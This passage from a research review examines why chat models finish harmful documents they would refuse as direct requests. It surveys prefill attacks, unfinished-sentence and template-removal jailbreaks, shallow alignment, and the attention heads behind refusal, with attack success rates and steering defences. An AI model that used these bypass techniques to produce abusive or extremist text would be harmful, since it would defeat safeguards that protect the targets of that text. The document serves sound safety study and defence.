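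That impression comes largely from the six older models of the nine, which date from 2024 or before. The table separates them from Qwen3, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2, using simple averages of the scores Chu and colleagues report for each model.

| Category of text | All nine models | Six older models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| Hate with threats | 1.37 | 0.79 | 2.52 |
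| Harassment | 1.76 | 0.82 | 3.63 |
| Harassment with threats | 2.03 | 0.81 | 4.49 |
| Graphic violence | 4.81 | 3.94 | 6.53 |

The newest models gave harmful answers in about half of the tasks involving threatening harassment. They did worse when a text contained threats than when it was only abusive, the opposite of what one would hope. They still handled hate best of the five categories. The high score for graphic violence is harder to interpret, because the category covers any gory depiction of death or injury, and a model might reasonably continue a gory war story.

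These scores pool all nine tasks, so they don't show how often a model extended a text in a given category. About 10.5% of the three newest models' harmful answers came from the extension task. If that share was the same in every category, these models would have given harmful extensions for about 17% of the hate texts, 38% of the harassment texts and 47% of the threatening harassment texts. These estimates are rough because the share could easily differ between categories, but nothing better seems to be available.

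### What the extensions added

The harmful extensions scored 4.8 for groundedness, which means they mostly restated, rearranged and elaborated on points already in the user's text. When the text is a manifesto or an abusive letter, rewording it can itself be the harm. Someone with a rambling page of grievances may want a version that reads well, and an answer that provided one would score close to 5 for groundedness.

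The average partly reflects how Chu and colleagues selected the answers. They measured groundedness only for answers that the filter had labelled harmful, and answers that stay close to a harmful text are the most likely to get that label. The texts were also complete, so a model could follow the instruction by padding them. A model given only the first paragraph of a manifesto has to invent far more, as GPT-3's polemics showed. Even when the texts were complete, GPT-5.2 departed further from them than the other models did, with a groundedness of 4.1 on extensions.

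Another experiment suggests that models are more likely to give harmful answers when they work only from a user's hateful text than when they can also use their own knowledge. Chu and colleagues gave six of the older models the 94 hate texts and asked them to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or the text and their own knowledge. People labelled the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 32 percentage points higher with the text alone, and three other models showed smaller increases. The two Llama models gave no harmful answers in either case.

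Gemini-3-Pro is an exception among the newer models. When asked to write posts about an invented ethnic group in the style of the supplied text, it gave harmful answers for 41% of the texts, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 2% for Qwen3. Those answers had a groundedness of only 1.8, so the content was mostly Gemini's own. In a similar test in 2020, the Middlebury researchers showed GPT-3 a piece of extremist writing, and it produced more of the same kind.

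### Why letters remain mostly untested

An abusive letter to a former partner would fall under harassment, or under threatening harassment if it mentioned violence. Chu and colleagues have only 53 harassment texts and 46 threatening harassment texts. They kept up to five answers to each question, so the 53 harassment texts could come from as few as 11 questions. Nothing in their method would have specifically produced letters, with a sender, a recipient and a history between them.

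The texts' artificial origin may matter less than expected. The team had a model rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan and compared the 184 rewrites that were still harmful with their originals. GPT-5.2 scored 3.27 on the real posts and 3.20 on the rewrites, and the other models showed similarly small differences. But forum posts address strangers, whereas a letter can frighten its reader with a remark about where she parks her car, which a filter that checks only the words cannot recognise as a threat. Chu and colleagues' human annotators labelled sentences harmless if their harm depended on context. Such cases made up less than 1% of their sample, but they would probably be much more common in letters.

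None of the filter's ten categories covers political extremism. A manifesto that attacks an ethnic group counts as hate, but one that justifies bombing government offices might fit no category unless it also describes the injuries. The hate scores are therefore a reasonable guide to racist manifestos but a poor one to other kinds.

### How often models agree without a document

Chu and colleagues didn't include direct requests, so their study can't show whether supplying a text makes a model more compliant. The nearest comparison for manifestos comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) gave each model a claim, for example in favour of mass murder or human trafficking, told it to persuade someone who had just objected, and counted how often it tried. The instruction was in the system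 prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, so it isn't quite the same as a direct request from a user.

In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in close to 0% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro tried in about 90% of cases on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35%. When the researchers removed the sentences describing the exercise as research and urging the model to try hard, Gemini 3 Pro still complied in 75% of cases. No test results for these models' successors seem to have been published.

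The gap between developers nearly disappears when the user supplies the text. On extension, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro were about two percentage points apart. Some of that similarity could come from the milder categories in Chu and colleagues' data, which a careful model needn't refuse. But on hate alone, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in 15% of tasks and Gemini-3-Pro in 21%, which is still far smaller than the difference between almost never and almost always. The two studies used different judges and slightly different OpenAI models, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The results do suggest that whatever OpenAI did to stop its models from arguing for atrocities had much less effect on how they treat text that is already abusive.

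The available figures for small open models show the opposite pattern. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them with 3,840 requests for extremist posts and articles, with no document to continue. Llama 3 produced extremist content for 3% of the requests, Llama 2 for 58%, Vicuna for 75% and Gemma for 97%. The extension rates in Chu and colleagues' study are lower for all four, at 1%, 8%, 39% and 17% respectively. The comparison is rough because many of the XGUARD requests disguised their purpose, the team used Llama 3 to detect extremist content, and the two studies tested different versions of Gemma. Even so, these figures show no clear equivalent of the large increase HarDBench found from direct requests to framed drafts. Pasted text is likely to matter most for models that refuse the plain request, because a model that already writes propaganda when asked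 has few refusals left to overcome.

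## Why would a trained assistant carry on a text it should decline?

A model's refusal of a plain request but willingness to finish a document on the same subject has two possible explanations. The continuation explanation is that the model falls back on what it learned before post-training, which was to continue any text in front of it. The instruction explanation is that the model is still working as an assistant, but follows an instruction to edit or extend a text without giving enough weight to what the text is about.

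The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the model is continuing text, its reply to the bread recipe that stops at "Cover the dough and leave it to" should start with "rise" and keep to the recipe's style, however the user words the request. It should be more likely to continue a recipe that breaks off mid-sentence than one that stops at the end of a step. It should also be no more likely than usual to translate or summarise a harmful text, because a translation or summary isn't what normally comes next in a document. If the model is following an instruction, it will probably begin with something like "Here's the completed recipe", and it should be as likely to translate a harmful text as to finish one. Its behaviour should then depend heavily on the wording of the request and little on where the text stops.

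No single reply settles the question, since an assistant that has been told to add only the missing words would also begin with "rise".

### What safety training changes, token by token

The main support for the continuation explanation comes from research on shallow alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families with their base models. When they gave the chat models 330 harmful instructions, almost every reply opened with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

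They then forced the base models to begin their replies with the same phrases, and had GPT-4 judge whether the full answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

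Starting a base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" makes the model almost as harmless as its chat version. People who write this rarely go on to do what was asked, and the base model has learned that pattern. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words likely.

To find out whether post-training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how far each chat model's predictions differ from its base model's at every position in a harmful answer. Both models had to read the same answers, so the team obtained one for each instruction from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards disabled. Let x be the instruction and y₍<k₎ the tokens of the answer before position k. Each model assigns a probability to every token v that could come next, and the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

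Dₖ = Σᵥ p_chat(v | x, y₍<k₎) × log [ p_chat(v | x, y₍<k₎) / p_base(v | x, y₍<k₎) ]

The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the first position, "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure". If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the chat model splits 60/40 between two tokens at a later position and the base model splits 50/50, the divergence is only 0.02.

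In both families, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the two models predicted much the same next words. As a result, when Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of the reply with more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of replies that turned out harmful rose from near zero to over 50%.

In their account, people who write example responses for instruction tuning don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Later training scores replies that the model produces itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is very little to penalise later in a reply.

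Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5. They attribute the drop to a training signal that weakens at later tokens. They also tried lowering, at each step, the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more strongly than the chat model did. After a prefill of four tokens, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than a point or two.

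Preferences left over from the base model seem to matter once a harmful reply has begun, but it's less clear that they are preferences for harm. Most of the tokens involved were punctuation, formatting and common words, and the most frequent was the marker that ends a turn. The intervention was also drastic, raising the divergence to between 6 and 10, several times what safety training had produced.

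### Why shallow alignment isn't enough

When the document is in the user's message instead of a prefill, the model writes its reply from the first token, where post-training changed its predictions most. If position were all that mattered, a completion request would be no more dangerous than a direct one.

It helps to split the probability in two, assuming that a reply which opens with a refusal stays harmless:

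P(harmful reply) = P(no refusal at the start) × P(harm, given no refusal at the start)

Shallow alignment makes a reply likely to turn out harmful once it has started without a refusal, but a completion request still has to make that kind of start more likely. If 5% of replies to a direct request start without a refusal, and 60% of those turn out harmful, then 3% of all replies are harmful. If a completion request raises the 5% to 95%, the total becomes 57%, although the model is no less safe than before in the later part of its reply. Shallow alignment explains why changing the opening has such large effects, but not what changes it. An unfinished sentence might change it by making the sentence's next word more likely than the "I" that starts a refusal, and an instruction to edit might do so by making "Here's" more likely.

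There is some direct evidence that an instruction can suppress refusal without any unfinished text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to answer with a single letter, the study's indicator of refusal collapsed and the model picked a letter. Merely presenting the item as multiple choice did not have this effect. Dictating the first token seems to prevent the model from starting a refusal. It made no difference whether the format instruction came from the user or the system prompt. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but the evidence linking the behaviour to particular attention heads held only for the Llama model.

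### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why safety training fails that are useful here. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set safety against the other two. The paper's best-known example forces the model to begin its reply to a harmful question with an enthusiastic yes. The second is mismatched generalization, which means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. For instance, a model may be able to read a request in an unusual encoding even though every harmful request in its safety training was in plain English.

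The idea of competing objectives doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because text prediction and instruction-following can both compete with safety. The same ambiguity arises when Kim and colleagues attribute HarDBench's results to a "completion instinct", which could mean a tendency to continue a text or a tendency to finish assigned work.

Mismatched generalization fits the instruction explanation better. If safety training consists mainly of direct requests, a model can learn to recognise harmful questions without learning to recognise harmful drafts. Kim and colleagues trained five models on direct requests alone. Mistral-7B became no safer on framed drafts, and the attack success rate changed by less than five points in three of the other four models.

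They also ran their prompts through two moderation filters.

| Prompt | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 85% | 47% |
| Draft alone | 19% | 36% |
| Draft with task framing | 22% | 28% |

A filter doesn't continue the draft, so its misses can't come from a pull towards doing so. They suggest that danger is harder to spot in a draft than in a question. But poor recognition doesn't fully explain the assistants' harmful answers. OpenAI's filter flagged framed drafts about as often as bare ones, whereas the assistants were about three times as likely to give a fully harmful answer to the framed ones. GPT-4o was also willing to edit drafts that it had itself judged dangerous.

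### How far refusal depends on the chat template

The continuation explanation assumes that a chat model goes back to completing text when it is used outside its usual format. Marks and colleagues report that this is broadly true. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

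In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects safety by removing parts of the chat template in turn from three small instruction-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, using 1,600 prompts based on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

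| Format of the prompt | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Without the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Without the markers for user and assistant | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain headings for instruction and response | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| The request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

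Every change to the template made the models less safe, but by very different amounts. Removing the whole template nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers for LLaMA but raised it by only three percentage points for Gemma. Even without a template, most prompts did not produce a harmful answer.

The models may not have refused, because a model that treats a bare request as raw text may add another question or drift to another topic, and a judge will count the result as harmless. This may be why Qwen's rate peaked when only the role markers were missing and then fell when everything else was removed too. Counting refusal phrases would create the opposite error. In a test on Gemma 4 31B, *ASCII Attack* (2026) found that bypassing the template had an effect of 52.5 percentage points when measured by phrase matching, three to six times the effect measured by judges of harmful content, because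 degenerate text contains no apologies.

Budathoki and colleagues were mainly studying distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. They distilled the small models on harmless instructions, with or without the chat template, and then tested all of them with the template. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 16% to 51% after training with the template, but only to 19% after training without it. They hypothesize that refusal is tied to the template's markers, so harmless training in the same format partly overwrites it. They build on a 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues, which found that the format of fine-tuning data affects how safe the model remains, and on *ChatBug* (2025), which traced some safety failures to chat templates.

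All this makes it plausible that a model that has stopped acting as the assistant will continue a harmful text. But a completion request leaves the chat template intact, so the document itself would have to make the model leave that role. Marks and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user's message contained only the code placeholder "{prompt}" and Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. A model can therefore continue a document inside a normal chat, although that message, unlike a completion request, didn't ask for anything.

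Other findings are mixed. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of five chat models' predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain of the next token. Entropy was clearly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's, which suggests that the models don't process a pasted document as if it were their own reply. Yet *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that a passage's style affects a model's internal representation of who wrote it more than the role markers do. The machine-written texts in HarDBench and in Chu and colleagues' study may therefore have looked more like an assistant's own words than a person's writing would.

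### Base models that refuse

The continuation explanation also assumes that a model that falls back on pretraining will comply. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless instructions. The team detected refusals by their opening phrases, so it may have missed some.

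Commenters objected that these weren't pure base models, pointing out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's training data and that Qwen2, the successor to one of the models tested, had learned partly from synthetic text and instruction data. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were just statements that it didn't understand. A team member later tested Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, and it refused 13%.

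Base models probably refuse largely because of how they are prompted. Kissane and colleagues formatted each instruction as a dialogue with labelled speakers, usually "user" and "assistant". A refusal is a plausible next line there, because assistants in books and on websites do turn down harmful requests. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples if the character were a henchman. The same model could refuse in a dialogue and continue a harmful procedure in raw text, since it would be predicting likely text in both cases.

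Base models can also be very sensitive to the first tokens of a reply. Wang and colleagues tested the base model Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe prompts, using two short openings for the reply that differed only in spacing and punctuation. One led to harmful answers 42.4% of the time and the other 0.2%. Post-training may have relied on this sensitivity more than created it.

Some newer assistants, by contrast, avoid certain harmful texts even outside a chat. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for an extremely dangerous procedure, as raw text without a chat template. It changed the subject every time. In another raw-text test, a user offers either a task the model tends to prefer or one it tends to avoid, depending on a coin toss, and the text stops just before the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the preferred task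 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model's odds were usually near even. If post-training can affect text outside the assistant's turn this much, falling back on text completion wouldn't be enough to make this model finish the most dangerous documents, though it may be enough for less extreme ones.

### Whose words is the model predicting?

Another view treats both explanations as cases of the same process. Since about 2022, several writers have argued that language models learn to simulate the authors and characters behind the text they predict, because text is easier to predict if you can infer who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On this view, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, and the model is still predicting text when it writes what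 the Assistant would say. One comment in the online discussion of Marks and colleagues' essay pictures this as two sets of circuits, one that simulates an author and another that selects what kind of author to simulate.

For a completion request, the model predicts the words of the manifesto's author under the continuation explanation, and those of an Assistant asked to edit the manifesto under the instruction explanation. The persona view also gives a reason why prefills work, since a reply that opens willingly is evidence of a willing speaker. An editing brief might likewise make compliance seem in character, because professional editors improve texts they disagree with and the training data includes many such editors. Marks and colleagues don't make this argument about editing, and it would need testing.

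*The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the internal activity of several models as they played many characters, and found that the main dimension of variation runs roughly from the Assistant to characters unlike it. According to Marks and colleagues, emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant's end, and its behaviour becomes less like an assistant's as it moves. The persona view suggests measuring whether a long extremist text has the same effect. If it does, that would considerably strengthen the continuation explanation.

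*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) disputes the view that the Assistant is just one persona among many. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. In its default role, it claimed 85% to 88% of its own summaries, 5% of those it had written as a pirate and almost none that people had written. G. then asked the same question while the model played other characters. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of their answers was how predictable a text was to the character compared with how predictable it was to the Assistant. Replacing the Assistant in this comparison with any of 22 other characters gave worse predictions. These are correlations in a single model, but they suggest that the Assistant remains a point of reference even when the model is playing someone else.

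*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reaches a similar view by argument. It starts from a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers held that Claude "realizes" the Assistant and doesn't merely role-play it. Jack Lindsey, one of Marks's co-authors, asked what the model is then doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. The post argues that the two roles differ because a model that takes itself for an AI assistant will find the users, files and code interpreters it expects, while one that takes itself for Kennedy will soon run into contradictions. Training that lets a model act and see the results should therefore strengthen the Assistant in particular.

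If that is right, a pasted text will seldom displace the Assistant, and a harmful completion is more likely to come from the Assistant itself. G. does report one result against this view. When the Assistant reads text written in another character's voice, its predictions are poor at first and improve as the text goes on, so a long document could gradually draw a model's predictions towards the document's author. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas can explain.

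### Which explanation fits which request

Instruction-following clearly explains compliance with requests to expand a document better than text continuation does. In HarDBench, task framing raised compliance sharply and bare drafts generally didn't, although a model that simply continues text should need no framing. This evidence is limited because most of those drafts had endings and left little to continue. Chu and colleagues' results avoid that problem. The models they tested produced harmful translations into Chinese nearly twice as often as harmful extensions, and a model that was only continuing an English text should not switch to Chinese.

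Blank-filling also seems to depend on the instruction. A model that continues text adds words at the end, so it needs an instruction to fill a gap in the middle. A request for only the missing words also restricts how the reply can begin, much as the demand for a single letter did.

Continuing a text that breaks off is the hardest case, and the one where the continuation explanation is most plausible. The next word of the broken sentence is a strong candidate for the first token of the reply, and once the model has written it, little stops it from writing the rest. Even then, post-training has some effect, since instruction-tuned models continued toxic half-sentences less harmfully than their base models did. Most likely, the instruction gets the reply past its opening, and habits from the base model then produce much of what follows. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

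### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test it by asking a model to finish an English document in French. A base model almost always continues an English text in English, so a French ending has to come from the instruction. They would run the test in a controlled setting on an open chat model and its base model, using harmful documents and, for comparison, harmless ones such as the bread recipe. Half the documents would break off mid-sentence and half at the end of a step.

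| Change to the request | If the model is continuing text | If the model is following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The document breaks off mid-sentence, not at the end of a step | More harmful replies | Little change |
| The user asks for the rest in French, not English | Far fewer harmful replies | Little change |

Safety training may be weaker in French, which would hide a real drop. The team should therefore send direct requests in both languages as a baseline and repeat the test with French documents and English endings.

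For the English endings, Qi and colleagues' divergence measure could show where in the reply each process takes over. Researchers would give the chat model the full completion request and the base model only the raw document, then compare the two models' predictions for the same words. If the chat model is only continuing text, the divergence should be low from the first token. If it is working as an assistant throughout, the divergence should stay fairly high, though researchers would need the harmless documents to learn how high it normally is when an assistant adds to someone's text. A mixture of the two would produce high divergence over the first few tokens, then a steep fall.

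## What happens inside the model when continuing and refusing compete?

Comparing a chat model's predictions with its base model's shows where in a reply they differ, but not which parts of the model cause the difference. Three studies from 2026 looked for those parts in open models. They found components that make refusal more or less likely once a harmful text has begun, and one study gives good evidence that the model continues the text mostly through ordinary text prediction. But nearly all the experiments presented the unfinished text as raw text or as the start of the model's own reply, so only some of the results apply to a document in a user's message.

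### Heads, neurons and activations

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list using attention heads and neurons. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so when a model reaches "leave it to" in the bread recipe, a head might add that "it" refers to the dough. Neurons work on one token's list at a time. Each neuron produces a high number when the list contains a particular pattern, and that number determines how much the neuron adds. The output of a head or neuron for a given text is called its activation.

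Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change an activation while the model is running, leave everything else alone and see what happens to the output. They might set the activation to zero, multiply it, or replace it with its value from a different prompt. However, multiplying an attention head's activation by five may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. The result then shows what the head can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

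### Refusals that wait for the end of the sentence

A refusal fits badly in the middle of a sentence. After "Cover the dough and leave it to", "rise" is grammatical and "I'm sorry" isn't, whereas almost anything can follow a full stop. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether this matters for safety in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They wrote 210 harmful questions in two forms, a complete one ending with a question mark and an unfinished one that replaced the question mark with a comma and a few words leading into an answer. They gave both forms to two sizes of Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen3, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

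Every model gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished form. When a model did refuse, it usually finished the broken sentence first, often with something harmful. Telling the model not to end its sentence delayed the refusal further, which suggests that the sentence boundary matters. This complicates the shallow alignment account, because the model seems to get another chance to refuse at the end of a sentence, though by then it may have written the harmful part.

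Whether an unfinished sentence draws more harmful answers than a complete question depends on its lead-in. Of the nine categories of lead-in that Kim, Park and Choi tested, those that introduce a method or a structure increased harmful answers the most. Hypothetical and corrective lead-ins produced fewer harmful answers than the complete questions did. One plausible reason is that a sentence that begins with a correction can grammatically end as a refusal. The researchers suggest several explanations of this kind but didn't test them.

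Their definition of success was very loose. A judge model scored harm from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0 as a success, although the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as safe. Counting only scores above 0.5 lowers the overall rate from 26% to 14% for complete questions and from 38% to 25% for unfinished sentences, so the difference remains. Human judges who assessed answers from the instruction-tuned Llama model also found harm more often after unfinished sentences (47% of cases) than after complete questions (25%).

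The chat template matters more. Kim, Park and Choi ran two models both with and without it:

| Model | Format | Complete question | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

The main results appear to come from runs without the template. In the comparison of judges on the Llama model, the rate for complete questions was 32.9%, the same as in the first row. Without a template, the model's first token comes right after the broken sentence, so the test is closer to raw text completion than to a chat.

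With the template, the unfinished sentence presumably sits inside the user's message, so these results are the closest the study comes to testing a completion request. Leaving the sentence unfinished raised Llama's rate by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 210 questions. It raised Qwen3-4B's rate by 23 points, far more than without the template. Kim, Park and Choi conclude that the vulnerability persists under chat templates, but their Llama result provides little support for this.

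Another odd result is that the template made Qwen3-4B less safe even on complete questions. Without the template, the model may sometimes not have answered at all. In one published example, the larger Qwen3 model responded to a complete question by continuing the user's message.

### Steering the neurons that go with full stops

If a model refuses only after finishing a sentence, ending the sentence sooner might make it refuse earlier. Kim, Park and Choi pursued this idea after finding that training a model to refuse mid-sentence generalised poorly. They looked for "termination neurons", whose activation rises at tokens such as full stops and question marks, and included any neuron whose activation had a correlation of at least 0.25 with those tokens. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so many of these neurons probably do other things as well.

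They then multiplied the neurons' activations while Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B continued harmful sentences. Raising the activations from a quarter of their normal strength to twice that strength produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At four times normal strength, refusals became less common and the models wrote unrelated text. The range that works might differ for another model.

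The team found a second group, "continuation neurons", which were active under one instruction but not another. The first instruction told the model to keep writing without ever ending the sentence, and the other told it to stop if it detected a harmful request. Amplifying these neurons made harmful answers more common.

This comparison doesn't isolate the urge to finish a sentence, because only one of the two instructions mentions harm. A follow-up test also suggests that the neurons suppress refusal generally. Kim, Park and Choi used XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Amplifying the neurons made the models answer more of both kinds, while reducing them to a quarter of their strength made the models refuse more of the unsafe prompts, with little effect on the harmless ones. The researchers say their study can't establish precise causal mechanisms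 at the level of neurons.

### Heads that promote refusal and heads that promote continuing

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two prompts with the same words. In the clean prompt, a harmful request and a short phrase that invites continuation are both in the user's message, and the model typically refuses. In the jailbreak prompt, the phrase comes after the marker that opens the model's reply, which makes it a prefill, and harmful answers are much more common. Because only the phrase's position changes, differences inside the model should reflect that position.

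To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded each head's activation. Then they ran it again with one head's activation swapped for its value from the other prompt, holding everything else fixed. The score for each head is

Δ = D(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

Each P is the model's prediction for the next token in one of the runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat and base models. Suppose the jailbreak prediction has a divergence of 2.0 from the clean one, and swapping one head reduces this to 1.5. That head scores 0.5, so the swap undid a quarter of the change.

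The paper appears to describe the swap backwards, with the jailbreak activation going into the clean run. In that case, a head that did nothing would leave the clean prediction unchanged and receive the highest possible score. The scores make sense only if the clean activation goes into the jailbreak run, which is also how Deng and colleagues interpret them.

Most heads scored close to zero, but a few in the middle and later layers scored clearly higher. The team set each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if harmful answers became more common without it, and a continuation head if harmful answers became less common. They then amplified or removed three heads of each type in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the attack success rate for the jailbreak prompt on three sets of harmful requests, with amplification by a factor of five.

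| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Amplifying the heads has large effects, and removing random heads has almost none, so the chosen heads matter. But removing the chosen heads is a better test of how much the model normally relies on them, and the effects of that are smaller. On AdvBench, removing the continuation heads prevents less than a third of the harmful answers. Removing the safety heads doubles the rate of harmful answers, but two-thirds of the answers are still harmless. Both refusing and continuing must therefore depend on many other parts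 of the model too.

The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to answer yes or no to whether a request was harmful. Removing LLaMA's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 52%, so those heads seem to help detect harm. Removing Qwen's made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold cut recognition from 97% to 45%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's heads produce refusals, and that amplifying them makes the model say no even when "no" means that the request is harmless. If that is right, safety heads are named for their effect and may work quite differently from one another.

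### Steering with both sets of heads

Deng and colleagues turned these heads into a defence called head competition steering. A model gives every possible next token a score before converting the scores into probabilities. For each token it writes, the steered model computes those scores three times: once normally, once with its safety heads amplified, and once with its continuation heads amplified. It then combines the scores:

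z = z_normal + α × (z_safety − z_continuation)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the normal scores are 2 for "I", which would begin a refusal, and 3 for "First", which would begin an answer. Amplifying the safety heads changes the scores to 3 for "I" and 2.5 for "First", and amplifying the continuation heads changes them to 1.5 for "I" and 3.5 for "First". With α = 2, the combined score is 2 + 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 5 for "I" and 3 + 2 × (2.5 − 3.5) = 1 for "First", so the model starts to refuse.

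Steering takes more computation because every token needs three passes through the model instead of one. To avoid this, the team trained a copy of the original model to imitate the steered one in a single pass, a technique called distillation. They measured other drawbacks with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Model | JailbreakBench attacks | MaliciousInstruct attacks | MMLU | IFEval |
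|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA, steered | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| LLaMA, distilled | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen, steered | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen, distilled | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Steering lowered Qwen's IFEval score by almost 11 points. Most of that loss may come from the three-pass arithmetic, since steering random heads lowered the score by 7 points and barely improved safety. Distillation recovered nearly all of the loss. Ordinary safety fine-tuning achieved similar attack rates for LLaMA and slightly worse ones for Qwen, and it lowered their IFEval scores by 5 and 13 points respectively.

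These results are promising for a defence against prefills, but Deng and colleagues chose the value of α that worked best on the same two sets of attacks they report, so the steered results are slightly optimistic. They also don't report how often the steered and distilled models refuse harmless requests. A model that became much more cautious could still score well in this table, because MMLU and IFEval contain few requests that an overcautious model would refuse.

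### Harm that the model represents but doesn't refuse

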